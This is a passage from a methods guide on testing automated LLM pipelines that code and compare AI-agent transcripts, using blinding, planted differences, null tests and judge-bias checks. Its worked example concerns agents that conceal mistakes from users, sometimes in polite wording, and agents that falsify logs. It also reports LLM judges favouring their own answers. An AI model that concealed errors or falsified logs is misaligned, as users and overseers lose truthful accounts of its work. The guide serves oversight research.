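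A successful guess shows that clues exist, but the coder might not use them. When models chose story elements from a shared list, Chae and colleagues found that a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Yet, as described earlier, the judges' apparent preference for their own selections didn't hold up.

Hiding a label can also leave a bias intact. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked medical answers with and without the names of the models that wrote them. All eight favoured their own answers when they could see the names, and hiding the names made no significant difference for seven of them. The eighth, Claude Opus, favoured its own answers slightly less when it could see the names. Blinding reduces bias that comes from a label, but this bias evidently came mostly from the answers themselves.

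### Planting a known difference

A planted-difference test checks whether the pipeline can find a difference that the researchers know is there. It has five steps:

1. Take transcripts from a single condition.
2. Split them at random into two groups.
3. Edit some of the transcripts in one group to create a difference of known size.
4. Run the whole pipeline, from coding to the final report, without revealing which group contains the edits.
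5. Compare the reported difference with the planted one.

*What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this design to test ways of comparing two groups of texts. In one test, a model wrote stories about male doctors, and the researchers changed pronouns so that 50% of the doctors were male in one group and 80% in the other. They also ran a version with only the first two sentences of each story, to fit more stories into the language models' prompts. The table shows whether each method detected the difference.

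| Method | 10 texts per group | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shortened texts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B, shortened texts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Word-frequency comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Premise, a data-mining program | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both language models missed the difference in the largest groups, although more texts should make a real difference easier to find. Current models can read far more text at once, so these cutoffs can't be used to predict where they would fail. But the result is a good reason to run the test with as many transcripts as the real analysis will use. In another test, which left out the language models because the texts were too long for them, the remaining methods mostly found frequent changes and did worse on rarer ones. A pipeline that finds a planted difference of 20 points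 may therefore still miss a difference of 2 points.

Researchers can also plant a difference, by training a model to behave in a known way, and check whether the pipeline detects it. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared trained models with the originals. Two automated methods detected that one model had learned to give risky advice, though it did so in only 3.4% of its answers to new prompts. Neither method detected that another model had learned to assume its user was female.

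The second failure happened because the model never expressed the assumption in its answers to the researchers' prompts. A test can therefore fail because the transcripts lack the planted behaviour, so researchers should check for it before blaming the coder.

### Testing for differences that aren't there

In a null test, researchers randomly split the transcripts from one condition into two groups and run the pipeline as if the groups were different conditions. Any difference beyond chance comes from the pipeline itself. Repeating the test with new random splits shows how often the pipeline produces such differences.

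People also find it hard to spot differences between groups of texts. Hedderich and colleagues showed 50 recruits two groups of short texts about farms that differed systematically only in the crops. Of those who saw no computer-generated hints, 25% noticed the crops, and 54% of the participants reported differences that weren't real.

The random-split test is most useful for steps that compare groups, such as a summariser that describes how they differ. If a coder reads each transcript on its own without knowing its group, a random split mainly tests the statistics. To test whether labels alone can produce a difference, researchers can attach the real condition names to the two random groups and see whether one appears.

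A simpler null test gives a judge two identical answers. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) uses "dark current" to mean that a judge prefers one of two identical texts when it could have called a tie. The term comes from the small current that flows in a light sensor when no light reaches it. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and a later revision added its main experiment.

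That experiment used 102 prompts from RewardBench 2, a public collection of prompts with better and worse answers. For each prompt, two judges compared the better answer with an exact copy of itself, and separately with a worse answer of similar length. They did this under two instructions. The neutral instruction was to pick the better answer, while the strict one allowed a choice only if one answer had a material advantage.

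The researchers set two pass rules in advance. The rate at which the judge preferred one of two identical answers had to be convincingly below 5%. The lower limit of its success rate at choosing the better answer had to be at least 75%.

| Judge and instruction | Preferences between identical answers | Chose the better answer (lower limit) | Passed both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% (77.9%) | Yes |
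| Qwen2.5 32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% (53.9%) | No |
| Qwen3.6 35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% (83.3%) | Yes |
| Qwen3.6 35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% (74.5%) | No |

All four combinations passed the null test perfectly, but the strict instruction made both judges worse at recognising a real difference. Under it, Qwen2.5 called a tie in 67 of 204 comparisons where one answer was worse, up from one under the neutral instruction. Usami and colleagues withdrew the June version's claim that a stricter instruction reduces false preferences without making the judge less able to recognise real differences. A pipeline that never reports a difference would pass any null test, so the test is of little use unless the pipeline is also tested on a planted difference.

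The inputs in a null test should resemble the real data. In an earlier part of the study, Llama 3.1 8B called a tie for all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of blank ones. Pooling the two sets gives a false-preference rate of 67%, which describes neither kind of input. Good overall results can also hide a weakness. On a larger set of 485 prompts, another judge passed both rules, but under the strict instruction it chose the better answer in only 38% of comparisons that tested precise instruction-following.

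Neither kind of null test can detect differential error caused by the text itself. The judge that misclassifies polite concealment as disclosure would pass, because two random halves of condition A contain about the same small number of polite messages. To find that error, researchers need to plant concealments in both styles or have people code messages from both conditions.

### Writing the summary

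Researchers should code conditions A and B with the same codebook but summarise them in separate prompts with the same headings. An ordinary program can then put the counts side by side. This prevents the summariser from blending the conditions or exaggerating their contrast, though the argument for it rests on reasoning rather than experimental evidence.

The pipeline should count how often each theme appears in each condition. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a judge to check every document in two collections for each proposed difference, and accepts the difference only if the rates are more than one percentage point apart. That threshold suits common behaviour but would discard the difference in falsified logs, which is 0.3 percentage points.

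Kempf and colleagues check each proposed difference by counting how often it appears in new texts rather than the ones that suggested it, which removes patterns that arose by chance. Their method suggested that a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, and a simple text search confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. They acknowledge that counting can check proposed differences but can't reveal the ones their method missed.

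Each claim should also link to the transcripts behind it. In the workflow that Jeldtoft and Yousef built, a program records which passage each code came from and which codes belong to each theme. The language model doesn't write these links, so it can't invent them. The links help readers discover a bad merge but don't prevent one, and the workflow still produced a theme that combined opposite attitudes to feminism.

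The workflow also keeps codes that fit no theme, and a fixed codebook needs an "other" category for the same reason. Researchers should compare how often the coder uses "other" in each condition. If the rate is 2% in condition A and 8% in condition B, agents under B are probably doing something the codebook doesn't describe.

Omissions are easier to find with a checklist. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* has one model list the facts in a medical consultation without seeing the clinical note. A model from a different family then checks whether the note contains each fact. For the invented experiment, the checklist could include every code that occurred at least once, even if it occurred only three times.

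Finally, someone should look for cases that contradict each claim. If the claim is that the prompt in B makes agents hide their mistakes, reading a random 20 of B's 600 full disclosures may show how they differ from the concealments, such as in how serious the mistake was.

### The rule of three

When people read a random sample and find no examples of a behaviour, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how common it could be. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent transcripts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately:

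upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of transcripts read

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 transcripts, the limit is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. If the true rate were 1%, only about 4.9% of samples of 300 would contain no examples (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The same rule explains why zero preferences in 102 pairs gave Usami and colleagues an upper limit of 2.9%.

The rule applies only when the sample is random, the transcripts are independent, and readers recognise the behaviour when they see it. If readers would notice only half of the falsified logs, the limit doubles to 2%. If the 300 transcripts come from only 30 tasks, they may provide much less information than 300 from different tasks.

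An upper limit of 1% may not be low enough. Condition B contains three falsified logs in 1,000 transcripts, and a random sample of 300 would miss all three about 34% of the time. Having found none, the researchers could correctly say that the rate is probably below 1%, but not that agents never falsify logs. To lower the limit to 0.1%, they would need to read about 3,000 transcripts, three times as many as they have for B.

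### The invented experiment from start to finish

Particle physicists often hide their real results from themselves until they have finished designing the analysis. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) applies this practice to AI agents. The agents first work on simulated data, which may contain a planted signal, and then on 10% of the real data. The system stops there until a person approves the full analysis. Researchers in the invented experiment can similarly hide the difference between A and B until the pipeline has passed its tests.

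The sample sizes and pass rules below are suggestions for this experiment, not established standards.

| Test | Sample | Pass rule | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden labels | Every prompt | No condition names or system-prompt text | Stop the run and repair the prompts |
| Blinding | 300 full disclosures per condition; train on 400 in total and test on 200 | At most 56% correct guesses | Remove the clue if possible; otherwise plant examples with and without it |
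| Planted difference | 400 transcripts from A in two groups; turn 40 partial disclosures in one group into concealments, 20 plain and 20 polite | Coder catches at least 18 of 20 in each style, and the report identifies the right group | Revise the codebook and test it on new examples |
| Planted rare behaviour | 30 transcripts with falsified logs | Coder catches all 30 | Have a program compare each log with the agent's recorded actions |
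| Null test | 100 random splits of A | At most 9 reported differences | Have a fixed statistical rule decide what counts as a difference |
| Human reading | 300 random transcripts per condition | Correcting the model's difference with the human codes moves it by at most 5 points | Report the corrected difference and look for the cause |

Most of these thresholds are set to allow for chance. A classifier that guesses at random would score above 56% on 200 transcripts about 4% of the time. A pipeline that reports a false difference in 5% of splits would fail the null test about 3% of the time, and one that does so in 15% of splits would pass about 6% of the time. A coder that catches all 30 planted logs probably misses fewer than 10% of similar logs, by the rule of three.

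Suppose the coder is the judge that labels polite concealment as tactful disclosure. The classifier predicts the condition correctly 80% of the time because agents under B write more warmly, so the blinding test fails. The researchers can't remove the warmth without rewriting the messages, which might change the wording they need to code, so they leave it in and rely on planted examples in both styles.

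In the planted-difference test, the coder catches 19 of the 20 plain concealments and none of the polite ones. It reports less than half of the planted 20-point difference. The researchers add a codebook rule that a message counts as concealment if it doesn't say anything went wrong, even if it invites the user to look through the folder. They write 40 new examples for the retest, since the coder might pass on the old ones only because those examples shaped the rule. This time it catches 19 plain and 18 polite concealments. With only 20 examples of each style, 18 successes are still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%, so the human reading remains necessary.

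The null test produces five differences in 100 splits, so the pipeline passes. The researchers code both conditions and compare them only after it passes. Two people then code the 600 sampled transcripts without seeing the model's codes. If their codes change the difference by more than five points, the researchers report the corrected figure as the result. If the automated coder still fails after several revisions of the codebook, the researchers should code a smaller sample by hand and drop the automated estimate.

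The coder also searches all 2,000 transcripts for falsified logs, and a person reads every transcript it flags. At a specificity of 99%, about 20 of these would be false alarms. This works only if someone has thought of falsified logs beforehand. Otherwise, they can be found only through the "other" category or the random reading, which has about a 66% chance of including at least one falsified log.

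### What the safeguards cost

Blinding can remove information that the coder needs. In *JockeyBench* (2026), agents forecast horse races from data with disguised names and values. Disguising them lowered every model's forecasting score. The drop was 0.011 for Claude Opus 5, compared with 0.135 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Suppose the prompt in B of the invented experiment said that another program would tell users about deleted files. An agent that didn't mention the deletion might then not be concealing anything, but a blinded coder couldn't know that.

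Partial blinding is often a reasonable compromise. Cuccarese's procedure, for example, allows researchers to keep disease names because the task may make little sense without them. Researchers can also have the model code the human-read sample both with and without the hidden information. If the model agrees less with fully informed human readers when it is blinded, it probably needs some of that information.

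Planted differences may be easier to find than real ones. Hedderich and colleagues note that their edits, which replaced particular words and phrases, may not resemble the changes that a new prompt or model causes. If a language model writes the planted concealments, they may also be too close to what the coder already recognises as concealment. It is better to plant real examples that people have already identified, but for rare behaviour there may be none.

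Human reading takes the most time. At five minutes per transcript, one person needs 50 hours to read 600 transcripts, and having two people read them all takes 100 hours in total. A researcher who only wants to know whether concealment differs between A and B may not need the pipeline. About 60 accurately coded transcripts per condition would usually be enough to detect the 20-point difference, and one person could read all 120 in ten hours. Automation is more useful for smaller differences and rarer behaviour, which are also the hardest cases to check with these tests.
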